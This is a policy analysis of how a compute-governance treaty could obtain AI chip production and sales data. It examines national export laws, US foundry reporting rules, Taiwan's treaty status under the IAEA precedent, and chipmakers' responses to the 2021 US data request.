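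Japan used a 1949 law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The law also lets ministers demand reports from exporters and inspect their premises. But companies can move production out of its reach. Japan had already begun in 2019 to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, and a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries there. A reporting law that covered only exports from Japan would miss such production, so it would have to cover subsidiaries abroad too.

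South Korea can license exports and restrict sales to particular buyers. It has also used a law on industrial technology to stop companies transferring know-how to China. That law could hinder reports to anyone outside the country, because it protects important memory technology and can require companies to get government approval before sending it abroad. The law would probably not cover a plain count of HBM stacks, but it might cover detailed yields or process data, and an authority would want the yields to check a company's figures.

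None of these licensing powers automatically gives a treaty body any information. They cover particular goods and destinations, and the ministry keeps the files unless a law lets it share them. A government that wanted production data from a chipmaker like TSMC, including data on chips sold at home, would probably have to pass a reporting law.

Governments can also be slow to use the powers they have. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their new controls in March 2023, but Japan did not start enforcing them until July and the Netherlands until September. CSIS reports that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. A late reporting law would do less damage than a late ban, because it could require companies to hand over records of earlier sales.

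### How the United States reaches foreign companies

The United States can act without waiting for these governments. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. If SK Hynix makes HBM in Icheon and sells it to a Chinese company, the sale can need an American licence even if the memory never passes through the United States. CSIS writes that the December 2024 version of the rule covers such memory, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopts equivalent controls.

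The same update covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains even one US-origin chip. It counted chips made with American machines as US-origin, which in CSIS's view includes effectively every chip on earth. Companies that deal in goods covered by these rules must keep records and give them to BIS on request. The quarterly reports that foundries already send to Washington are based on the same US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods.

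Taiwanese companies reacted to American export rules before Taiwan had finished writing its own. 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026) describes a draft rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security published in November. The rule would require export licences when a chip's designer is in China or several other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, paused some orders for Southeast Asia while it waited for licences, although the region accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business.

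That is strong evidence that Washington can change what foreign companies do, but a treaty that included China could hardly depend on that power. China objects to other countries applying their laws beyond their own borders, and it would have to trust the United States to pass on complete data about American companies as well as Chinese ones. The United States could also stop sharing data whenever relations worsened. And companies would have a reason to replace American technology.

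### Taiwan's plans for 2026

Taiwan's own powers matter most, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, but they are limited. In June 2026, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were still not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Officials could warn a seller about American law, but prosecutors had to find a different offence, as they did in May when they detained suspected smugglers for falsifying documents. The main exception was that, since June 2025, Taiwanese firms had needed permission to do business with Huawei or with SMIC, China's largest foundry.

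In *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, 許 (2026) reported from a parliamentary hearing on 2 November that Taiwan's control list for China covered 12 categories of wafer-making equipment but no chips. By then, prosecutors in the port of Keelung had charged eight people over AI servers from the American company Supermicro that went to China.

In a trade agreement with the United States in February, Taiwan had agreed to issue "additional regulatory measures to prevent diversions of advanced semiconductors", according to a law firm's summary, Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500 or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China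 with five-year prison terms*. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reported that the ministry planned to align its rules with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule.

People at the November hearing disagreed about how to do this. Some legislators wanted a new article in the Foreign Trade Act, with a longer list of goods, heavier penalties and a ban on sending goods to China through third countries. A law professor argued that the ministry could extend the list under its existing powers, which would make the list quicker to update. Taiwan also has to decide how closely to follow American export listings. A researcher advised the government to examine older listings itself instead of adopting every one automatically (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026).

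Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* reports that on 6 December the ministry was still "reviewing supporting measures" and gave no details.

Even if Taiwan adopts all of this, the new offence will be shipping without permission, so TSMC could comply fully without ever reporting its total output. The ministry would learn about exports of listed chips and servers from licence applications, but an accelerator installed in a Taiwanese data centre would not need a licence. The trade agreement may also limit what Taiwan can require of American companies operating there, such as Micron. Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Chinese Taipei signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes a ban on forcing them to hand over technology or proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business, with an exception for regulators and courts. A reporting law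 would have to fit within that exception if it required more than sales and quantities.

### Taiwan's place in a treaty

Taiwan could not join a compute agreement as a state party. The People's Republic of China took over its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and Beijing opposes Taiwan's membership in organisations of states. China would be a founding member of the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, and it would almost certainly reject a text that treated Taiwan as a state. But if the agreement left Taiwan out, the treaty body would have no legal way to obtain TSMC's production records.

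The IAEA has dealt with this problem for half a century. It made one agreement directly with the Republic of China, the official name of Taiwan's state, covering a single research reactor. That agreement took effect on 13 October 1969, according to IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969). American officials inspected other nuclear material in Taiwan under a 1955 agreement with the United States, until a three-party agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA transferred the inspections to the IAEA. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission dates the signing of the three-party agreement to 1964, although the text it cites, IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), was published eight years later.

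These arrangements outlasted Taiwan's expulsion from the IAEA and the end of American diplomatic recognition in 1979. The Commission and the IAEA extended them in 1998, when Taiwan accepted the measures of the Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters. The IAEA still inspects the island's nuclear material and reports the results under the heading "Taiwan, China". Beijing has tolerated this, perhaps because it also wants to be sure that Taiwan has no nuclear weapons.

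However, enforcement depended on the United States. The reactor covered by the 1969 agreement became part of a secret weapons programme. IAEA inspectors noticed irregularities in the 1970s, and a Taiwanese nuclear scientist later told the CIA about the programme. In 1988 the United States pressed Taiwan into closing the reactor, and Taiwan had little choice because it relied on American protection and nuclear fuel.

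A three-party agreement on chips could work much like the nuclear arrangement. TSMC would report to a ministry in Taipei, and the ministry would send its declaration to the treaty body under an agreement that the United States also signed. China, as a member of the treaty body, would see the results without signing anything with Taipei. But the nuclear arrangement began while Taiwan still had its UN seat, and Beijing would have to accept a chip agreement from the start. American pressure might also be weaker this time, because the United States depends on TSMC's chips.

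A compute agreement could also admit customs territories, as the World Trade Organization does. Taiwan belongs to the WTO, alongside China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The February trade agreement uses the same name for the territory it covers. Its parties are two offices that do the work of embassies: the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) for the US, and for Taiwan the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). The agreement places duties on TECRO "through its Designated Representative", so that Taiwan's authorities can carry them out without being called a government in the text. The two offices have handled security matters before. AIT lists agreements from 2006 on inspecting shipping containers and on trafficking in nuclear material.

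Taiwan also follows some international rules although it has no seat in the bodies that make them. Its trade administration keeps an export list of more than 11,480 organisations and people, based mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to 中央社訊息平台's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*. Its financial intelligence unit belongs to the Egmont Group. At the November hearing, a trade scholar suggested that Taiwan needed only technical cooperation, not an international agreement, to stop chip smuggling. That may be right for smuggling cases, but a treaty body would want a firmer commitment, since either side could end informal cooperation without breaking any promise.

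### Reporting directly or through governments

Companies could also send their data straight to the treaty body, which would save time. TSMC's customers can already check the progress of their orders at any hour, so the company could probably provide daily figures if it had to. A delay of a few months would matter little for an annual count of new chips, but much more if inspectors wanted to stop a shipment to a smuggler.

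A stronger argument for direct reports is that governments may have reasons to delay or withhold information. Taiwan and South Korea depend heavily on chip exports and might be slow to forward figures that embarrassed their largest companies. Any government might want to hide chips bought for its armed forces. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would keep gathering their own information, so neither would rely entirely on forwarded reports. That would help the two largest powers more than members with small intelligence services.

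If no law requires a company to report directly to a treaty body, its reporting is voluntary. It could stop when a customer complained or the figures became embarrassing, and nobody could punish it. Its home country's law might even forbid the reports, to protect trade secrets or sensitive technology. If the treaty body had a complaint, it would still have to ask the home government to act. So direct reporting can't replace national law, except perhaps where the treaty body controls a licence that the company needs.

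A national law could require a chipmaker to send the same report to its home ministry and the treaty body on the same day. The ministry could still investigate and punish violations, but it could not change the figures unnoticed, because the treaty body would have the original. Governments would probably object to revealing military orders to foreigners. The agreement could let a ministry black out the names of certain buyers but not the quantities, so that the totals would still add up.

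To protect TSMC, the ministry and the treaty body would also have to use the same definitions. If they disagreed about how to count a cancelled order or a half-finished accelerator, either could accuse the company of lying when it had followed the other's instructions.

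## The quarterly reports foundries already send to the US government

Foundries that make advanced AI chips with American technology must already tell BIS every quarter what they sold to certain chip designers, even if the foundries are in Taiwan or South Korea. This requirement comes from the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS (2025) published in January 2025, three months after TSMC warned that chips it had made might have reached Huawei.

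BIS wrote the rule to keep AI chips away from Chinese buyers, not to produce a count, but it is still probably the closest existing model for what a compute agreement would require of TSMC. BIS chose foundries because there are so few of them, which is also the reason the treaty drafts give for monitoring the supply chain.

### Why BIS presumes that a chip is controlled

American controls on AI chips depend mainly on performance. The strictest category, called 3A090.a, covers chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. A chip that scores as low as 1,600 also falls into the category if its performance per square millimetre is high enough.

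A foundry often can't work out a chip's score, though the designer easily can. BIS acknowledges that a customer's design file may not reveal the chip's performance, even where the contract lets the foundry analyse it. From October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a much more powerful product.

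The 2025 rule therefore shifted the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or uses transistors that are not flat, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. The foundry knows which process it used, so a customer can't avoid this test by lying. But the test also applies to phone processors and many other harmless products, so foundries need a way to let those through.

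### How a foundry overcomes the presumption

A foundry can treat a chip as uncontrolled if an approved or authorised designer gives it a datasheet showing that the chip is below the performance limits. BIS trusts these two classes of company to describe their own products accurately.

For other designers, the foundry needs a transistor count from a company that BIS trusts. The foundry can itself certify that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors if it packages the chip outside Macau, China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. An approved packaging company can certify the same for chips it packages. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028, presumably by oversight.

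The foundry estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. If a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors and passes. Two of these dies in one package count as 50 billion and fail, even if the customer ordered and described them as separate small chips.

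The calculation uses the density the process can achieve, so a customer gains nothing by claiming that its layout is unusually sparse. The foundry can do the calculation without opening the design file, but it has to know how many dies go into each package, which is why BIS cares so much about who does the packaging.

A foundry that can't overcome the presumption must follow the licensing rules for a 3A090.a chip. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, and BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to their designer or to a packaging plant. It does not apply when the finished accelerator later goes to a server maker or a data centre.

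### Approved and authorised designers

The first list of approved designers named 33 companies, most of them American. The American companies include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras, along with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which design AI chips for their own data centres. The foreign companies include MediaTek of Taiwan, NXP of the Netherlands and Sony of Japan, but none is South Korean. A separate list of 24 approved packaging companies includes ASE, Amkor, TSMC and Samsung.

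US agencies chose these first companies after looking at their ownership, their trade in chips and their record of obeying export controls. Later applicants must describe any links to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips they expect to handle, with performance figures and known end uses, and agree to let American officials inspect their premises. They must also tell the government promptly if anything important in the application changes. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't apply.

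Authorised designers do not go through this vetting. Under the original rule, a company qualified if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, had no parent in China or another embargoed country, and agreed to give its foundry the information the foundry must report.

BIS uses this last condition to get customers' consent, rather than ordering foundries to break their contracts. A designer must agree to the reporting before the foundry can accept the designer's own performance figures, and the foundry can point to that agreement if the designer later complains.

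A designer may refuse to let the foundry report to BIS. If its chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a transistor count from the packaging company may still exempt it from the licensing rules. A large AI processor can't qualify this way, so the foundry would have to follow those rules, and BIS would also learn the buyer and intended use from a licence application. Designers of AI chips therefore agree under pressure. Their agreement covers only reports to BIS, so a foundry would need another legal basis to send the same figures to a treaty body, or even to its own government.

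### What a report contains

Suppose a start-up in Munich hires TSMC to make an AI processor on a 5-nanometre process. The start-up is not on the approved list, but it has its headquarters in Germany and agrees to let TSMC report on it, so it counts as an authorised designer.

TSMC then has to complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about its customer. Some concern the customer itself, such as whether it lacks a website or gives an invalid address. Others cover whether its owners, managers or business partners appear on American lists of restricted parties or have links to embargoed countries. The rest concern the order, such as whether the quantity is too large for a company of that size, whether the customer is paying more than the market price, and whether the final destination is a freight company. Every "yes" is a warning sign that TSMC has to investigate, and it must record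 how it resolved the matter before going ahead.

If TSMC sells the start-up 20,000 of the processors in September, it must report them by 30 November. Section 743.9 of the export regulations requires the following:

- the designer's name, address and contact person
- the completed vetting form
- the name of each product and, if known, its model number
- the quantity sold during the quarter

The foundry puts its name and address at the top of each page and emails the report to BIS. The quarters end in January, April, July and October, and each report is due within 30 days of the quarter's end. That is half the 60 days governments have for their quarterly reports on nuclear equipment under the Additional Protocol.

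These reports lack information a treaty body would need. They contain no wafer counts or yields, so nobody could check the reported quantity against the foundry's production. They do not mention HBM, and they need not name the packaging plant or the data centre that will use the chips. Section 743.9 also doesn't explain how to count chips when a foundry ships whole wafers. In the invented example with 10,000 wafers of one design, the foundry could report 600,000 chips or only the 420,000 that worked.

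The rule's introduction and its binding text also differ in places. According to the introduction, the first reporting period began on 31 January 2025, but the text gives the date as 15 January. The introduction calls for the quantity of every chip that BIS presumes to be controlled, while the text calls for the quantity of chips "classified" as controlled. On a narrow reading, a foundry could leave out the number of chips that a designer's datasheet had placed below the limits, which are the chips a dishonest designer would want to go uncounted.

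Reporting seems to take companies little time. BIS expected the new requests and reports together to produce 1,704 submissions and take companies 385 hours. That is less than ten weeks' work for one person, or about 14 minutes per submission. The estimate looks low for a form with 21 questions, but even ten times as much work would be a small burden for TSMC.

### Why the reports do not add up to a total

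The reports cover authorised designers only. This table shows who appeared in them under the original rule:

| Designer | How its chips overcome the presumption | In the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia or AMD | The designer's own performance figures | No |
| Authorised, such as the Munich start-up | The designer's own performance figures | Yes |
| Neither, such as a company based in Malaysia or China | A transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company | No |

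So BIS would learn about the start-up's 20,000 processors but not about the millions that TSMC makes for Nvidia. Section 743.9 requires reports only on authorised designers and exempts any that are also approved, although one sentence in the rule's introduction suggests that foundries report on approved designers too. If the start-up won approval, foundries would no longer have to report on it, even if it then sold ten times as many chips.

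The exemption makes sense for an export control agency, because BIS wanted to watch the companies it knew least about and considered Nvidia unlikely to lie to TSMC about what a chip could do. A compute agreement would need reports on the exempted designers, because their chips provide most of the world's AI computing power.

The quarterly reports also omit Chinese designers. A company headquartered in China can belong to neither class, so even a chip that Huawei had ordered openly would never appear in the reports, and BIS would have to learn about it from a licence application. An authority that received only these reports would learn nothing about the largest American designer or the largest Chinese one.

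BIS could close part of this gap quite easily. It reserved the right to impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packaging companies that raise security concerns. It could also drop the exemption by amending section 743.9. TSMC would then report its sales to Nvidia as it does its sales to the start-up. It already has the figures because it invoices Nvidia for the chips.

### The doubt after May 2025

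The Foundry Due Diligence Rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published a day earlier. That rule required a licence to send chips in the 3A090.a category anywhere in the world, with exceptions for low-risk sales. Together the two rules gave foundries and designers a strong reason to cooperate, because a chip that failed to overcome the presumption could need a licence even to travel from a TSMC fab to a packaging plant elsewhere in Taiwan.

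In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The foundries' first quarterly reports were due on the last day of that month. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear after the announcement which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid, because some had restated earlier BIS guidance.

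BIS did not withdraw the foundry rule, so foundries still had to report. But designers now had less reason to consent. Without a worldwide licence requirement, the Munich start-up could argue that its chips needed no licence to move around Taiwan or to reach Germany, whatever BIS presumed about them. It would then have gained little by letting TSMC report on it.

The same uncertainty affected sales of finished chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement made it possible for Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for such sales. By then it was unclear how many chips Chinese companies had obtained this way.

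### The extension to 31 December 2026

The original rule made authorised status temporary. Designers that met the conditions would keep it automatically until 13 April 2026. After that, they would also have to apply for approved status, and they would lose authorised status 180 days after applying.

Six days before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explains that companies needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process applications. The extension changed nothing else, but it showed that BIS still regarded the foundry rule as in force almost a year after the agency had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

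BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and add 20 approved designers. Each new approval removes a designer from the quarterly reports, so the reports would cover less as more designers were approved.

The reports might eventually cover almost no designers. A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 would remain authorised for 180 days, until 29 June 2027. By then it would either have won approval, which would exempt it from the reports, or have lost its status. If the rule is read literally, a designer that applied before July 2026 and is still waiting for an answer would lose its status even sooner, as soon as the deadline passes, because its 180 days would already have run out.

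Under the notice, BIS must receive applications by 31 December. The regulation itself seems to allow later applicants 180 days of authorisation too, so a few newcomers might keep appearing in the reports. Either way, the government uses the foundries' reports to watch designers only until it has vetted them. A treaty body would need reports for as long as the agreement lasted.

### What changed on 19 November 2026

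BIS's next rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was much broader. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it is already binding although the public can comment until January. It formally repealed the worldwide licence requirement, which the government had never enforced, and replaced it with licence requirements for fewer destinations. These cover China and other countries that had already faced controls, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

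The rule also made the presumption harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster explain that it reduced the options for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. These designers had relied on transistor counts from foundries and packaging companies. The South Korean technology newspaper ETNews (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* that the US government had sharply restricted the route through approved packaging companies. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

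BIS will probably learn more as a result, although not from the quarterly reports. Under the old rule, a small chip for a designer in Malaysia could be exported without a licence based on its transistor count, and section 743.9 did not require anyone to report the sale. If the transistor count is no longer enough, the foundry may need a licence, and BIS would then see the order before the chips leave.

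Foundries still appear to have to file their own reports under the new rule. BIS does not mention these reports in its summary of the rule, and Morrison Foerster still distinguishes approved and authorised designers from the rest. The rule amends part 743 of the regulations, which contains the reporting duty, so some details may have changed. But the amendment may only concern a new set of reports, which exporters must file if they sell advanced chips without a licence to American companies in the five added countries.

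The new exporter reports could be more useful to a compute agreement than the foundry reports. If an American cloud company installs Nvidia accelerators in Malaysia, the exporter must report the sale to avoid needing a licence, but the foundry reports would leave those accelerators out because Nvidia is an approved designer. BIS eased the rules for exporters, as it did for chip designers, in return for information.

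The rule also covers computing power rented abroad, which sales records don't show. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Data centres, exporters and foreign foundries must all investigate who owns their customers. The old vetting form already asked about end uses at the time of the order, but this control continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing power to such companies, its owner or operator will need a licence.

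### How the chip industry reacted

In South Korea, ETNews reported immediate fears that the rule would hurt Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging companies, because they had used the fast route for orders from designers in third countries. Samsung has far less business making chips for outside designers than TSMC does, so turning customers away would hurt it more. Gigabyte's pause on some Southeast Asian orders was also about licences.

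These reactions concern licences and delays, so they are little evidence of whether foundries mind reporting itself. A foundry might even prefer sending a short report on every customer to having to refuse some of them. Samsung would lose an order if a designer could not get a licence, but sending BIS the designer's name and a quantity would lose it business only if the designer moved to a foundry that didn't report.

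The November rule also shows how little say the foundries have in the system. Foundries in Taiwan and South Korea had to comply on the day the rule appeared in the US government's official journal. Even BIS seems to have had limited control over the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Morrison Foerster links the rule's timing to worldwide attention to chip diversion and the prospect of tough questions from Congress.

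### What a treaty body could copy

The presumption would work well in a treaty. It starts from the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and uses a transistor estimate that the foundry can calculate without seeing the customer's secrets. A customer that wants an exemption has to provide evidence, so the foundry doesn't have to prove that anyone lied.

A treaty would need different limits, however, because a buyer could stay below 30 billion transistors per package and connect thousands of packages in a data centre. This matters more to an authority that wants to know how much computing power exists than to an agency looking for disguised high-end chips. The treaty could also require reports on smaller chips once sales to one designer passed a certain quantity.

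A treaty could obtain designers' consent in the same way, by having member states require foundries to accept orders for advanced chips only from designers that agree to let the foundry report the sales. TSMC would then not have to negotiate separately with each designer, and no designer could get better terms by threatening to move to a foundry in another member state. The reports could keep the same format, with added figures for wafers, yields and packaging destinations.

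But the present system depends on American law. TSMC and Samsung report to Washington because of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which still applies worldwide under the November rule, according to Morrison Foerster. A treaty body would have no such power. The draft by Scher and colleagues could provide a substitute, because it would presume approval for chip sales between member states. If approval depended on the foundry having filed its reports, a company that stopped reporting would have its exports blocked.

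China could hardly accept the American categories of chip designer, because the rule sorts companies partly by nationality and bars Chinese-owned companies from both approved and authorised status. An agreement with China as a founding member would have to apply the same test to Huawei and Nvidia. It would have to drop the American exemption for trusted companies, or China would demand its own list of them.

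A treaty would also need more stable rules. US law let BIS move the April deadline without first asking for comments and put the November rule into effect on the day it was published. If a treaty body adopted the American definitions, the US government could change what TSMC had to report under the treaty. If the treaty body wrote its own definitions, TSMC would have to keep two sets of reports, and a new American rule could immediately make them differ.

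## Customer confidentiality and the 2021 US request for data

American law requires foundries to file their quarterly reports. In September 2021, by contrast, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world to share information voluntarily about their inventories, sales and customers. Their answers are the best evidence so far of what chipmakers will tell a foreign government when no law requires them to.

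### What the department asked

A worldwide chip shortage had stopped production at car plants, and officials suspected that some buyers were hoarding. BIS, in its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), put 13 questions to companies that make or sell chips and another 13 to companies that buy them. The deadline was 8 November. Among other things, it asked producers for:

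- annual sales of their main types of chip from 2019 to 2021, by expected use
- the past month's sales of the products with the longest order backlogs, and where they were made and packaged
- the three largest customers for each of those products, with each customer's share of sales
- stocks of finished, half-finished and incoming goods, measured in days
- any spare capacity, and how the company shared out scarce supply

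A compute agreement would need much of the information requested in 2021. The form also covered inventories and packaging locations, which the foundries' current reports to BIS omit.

The department let companies file one version for the public and another, marked "business confidential", for the government alone, so no company had to publish its customer list.

Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era national security law. If companies didn't comply, she told Reuters, "they'll leave me no choice", according to Nikkei Asia's *TSMC Weighs Response to U.S. Call for Supply Chain Disclosures* (2021). Shepardson (2022) wrote in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* that the United States could compel foreign chip companies with American operations to answer. TSMC was building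 a plant in Arizona at the time, so the threat was serious.

### The reaction in Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, told reporters on 6 October that the company would not hand over sensitive information, "particularly client data". Taiwan's economy ministry had already said the island's chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. A legislator from the main opposition party asked whether TSMC would still be competitive if it gave the US government everything it wanted, and an investor asked a court to stop the company from naming its customers to foreign governments. SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) describes these reactions, which came within two weeks of the request.

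Kung Ming-hsin, now Taiwan's economy minister, was calmer. He sat on TSMC's board in 2021 and oversaw the state fund that was its largest shareholder. After a first look at the questions, he thought it was possible to answer them without exposing clients' secrets.

South Korean companies worried about their own secrets as well as their customers'. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) quoted an unnamed source who said that leaked answers would make it "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another". The source thought memory makers had more to lose than foundries because many devices use the same memory design. An analyst at SK Securities added that giving Washington information on Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks. The Japan Times reported concern in China that the United States would use the data to sanction Chinese companies.

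The South Korean government said little about refusing the request. Its finance ministry called the companies' answers a "voluntary submission" and said they were negotiating with Washington over how much to include.

### What the companies supplied

All three companies met the deadline, and none of them named its customers:

| Company | Public part of its answer | Customers | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
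| TSMC | One document out of three | Not named | Left out of the public form |
| Samsung | None | Not named | Withheld |
| SK Hynix | Some of the data | Not named | By industry, such as computers, not by product |

TSMC's public form gave revenue figures for 2019 and 2020 and the share of its production that went to different chip types. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) could not establish what was in the two restricted documents, but TSMC maintained that its response contained no customer-specific information. An analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance* noted that TSMC's forecast for 2021 was public anyway.

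The details on Samsung's and SK Hynix's inventories come from Kim's *US May Increase Pressure for Additional Semiconductor Data*, which relied on industry sources. Smaller companies responded similarly. Taiwan's ASE, which packages chips, left most of its public form blank and attached a restricted data sheet, while the Israeli foundry Tower described its customers' industries without naming the customers.

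The department had agreed to some of this. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) reports that the department let companies group their sales under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of listing them by client. Samsung also said it had consulted the department before leaving out customer information.

On deadline day Raimondo told Bloomberg that the chief executive of every major chip producer had promised her "the data that we've asked for". Either the chief executives had promised more than their companies delivered, or she counted the reduced version as what she had asked for. An authority planning a compute agreement should therefore not rely much on a chief executive's general promise to cooperate.

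In January 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce published *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. More than 150 companies had replied, including nearly every major chip producer. The typical buyer's stock of the chips it found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, and demand for these chips was as much as 17 percent higher than in 2019. The worst shortages were in older products, such as microcontrollers made on 40- to 250-nanometre processes. Most companies blamed too little wafer-making capacity.

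This was a useful picture of an industry that had been hard to observe, but the stock figures came from the companies that bought the chips. A carmaker can report how many chips it has in stock without breaking a promise of confidentiality. A compute agreement could likewise get a good deal of information from data-centre owners, as long as they were honest.

The survey was much weaker at catching dishonest buyers. Raimondo said it had produced no evidence of hoarding, but a company with a secret stockpile would have been unlikely to report it. The department also could not compare a buyer's answers with its suppliers' sales without customers' names. An authority looking for undeclared AI chips would need to make that comparison.

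Raimondo acknowledged that "in a few instances" the department had not received what it needed. She planned to approach the companies involved one by one but declined to name them. The department also said it was sharing its findings with foreign governments.

The shortage was a weak reason for TSMC or SK Hynix to disclose confidential data. It mostly concerned cheap, older chips, and SK Hynix stressed in its public answer that the company had little to do with the shortage in cars. The companies might be more forthcoming if their governments had signed an agreement on AI. In 2021 TSMC would not give Washington customer data even in confidence, but since 2025 it has had to report some designers' names and quantities every quarter. The later reports had legal backing and the designers' consent, which suggests that legal cover matters a great deal.

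### Non-disclosure contracts

Samsung cited "contractual obligations" as its reason for not naming any customers. A chip designer has to tell its foundry about a product long before announcing it, so the two normally sign a non-disclosure agreement first. Chipmakers rarely publish these contracts, but in most non-disclosure agreements, each side promises to use the other's information only for the agreed work and to show it only to people who need it.

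Most also allow a company to disclose information when a law, court or regulator requires it to, usually on condition that it warns the other party first and discloses no more than it must.

The 2021 request would not normally have triggered such an exception, because answering it remained voluntary despite Raimondo's threats. An actual order under the Defense Production Act might have made things easier for Samsung, which could then have told its customers that it had no choice.

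So these contracts mainly block voluntary reporting. If South Korea passed a law that required Samsung to report its sales of AI chips, a customer would have little ground for complaint. It is less clear whether Samsung could report under a foreign law. That depends largely on whether the contract's exception for legally required disclosure covers any government or only those with authority over the company. A request from a treaty body would not normally count as a legal requirement unless a member state had made such requests binding.

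Even under a reporting law, if TSMC still had to warn a buyer it suspected that it was about to report the order, the buyer could move the chips first. Lawmakers could forbid such warnings, as they do for banks that report suspected money laundering.

Customers can also give their consent, as Taiwan's economy ministry pointed out in 2021. A foundry could include permission to report in its standard terms, but it would have to renegotiate existing contracts, and its largest customers have the most power to refuse.

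Customer confidentiality does not explain why Samsung withheld its stock levels. A company is generally free to disclose its own total output, its capacity and the number of memory chips it has in stock, and when it withholds those figures it is usually protecting its own interests, not its customers'.

### Contracts that keep foundries from looking

A foundry may also have promised not to study the design it receives. In its January 2025 rule, BIS wrote that contracts could prohibit foundries from analysing confidential material, such as a design file, that might give them a clearer idea of a chip's performance and use. BIS gave no figures on how common such terms are.

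The design file describes the shapes the foundry has to print on each layer. The foundry's software checks whether its machines can print them, for example whether two wires are too close together. Working out what the circuits do is closer to reverse engineering, and a designer has good reason to forbid it because the foundry also works for the designer's competitors.

An ordinary reporting law would not solve this problem. Confidentiality agreements usually let a company disclose what it knows when the law requires it, but they don't clearly allow the company to carry out a new analysis. TSMC could comply with a law requiring "any information it holds" about a chip's performance by truthfully answering that it held none. Lawmakers would have to require the analysis itself, or forbid foundries from accepting contracts that prohibit it.

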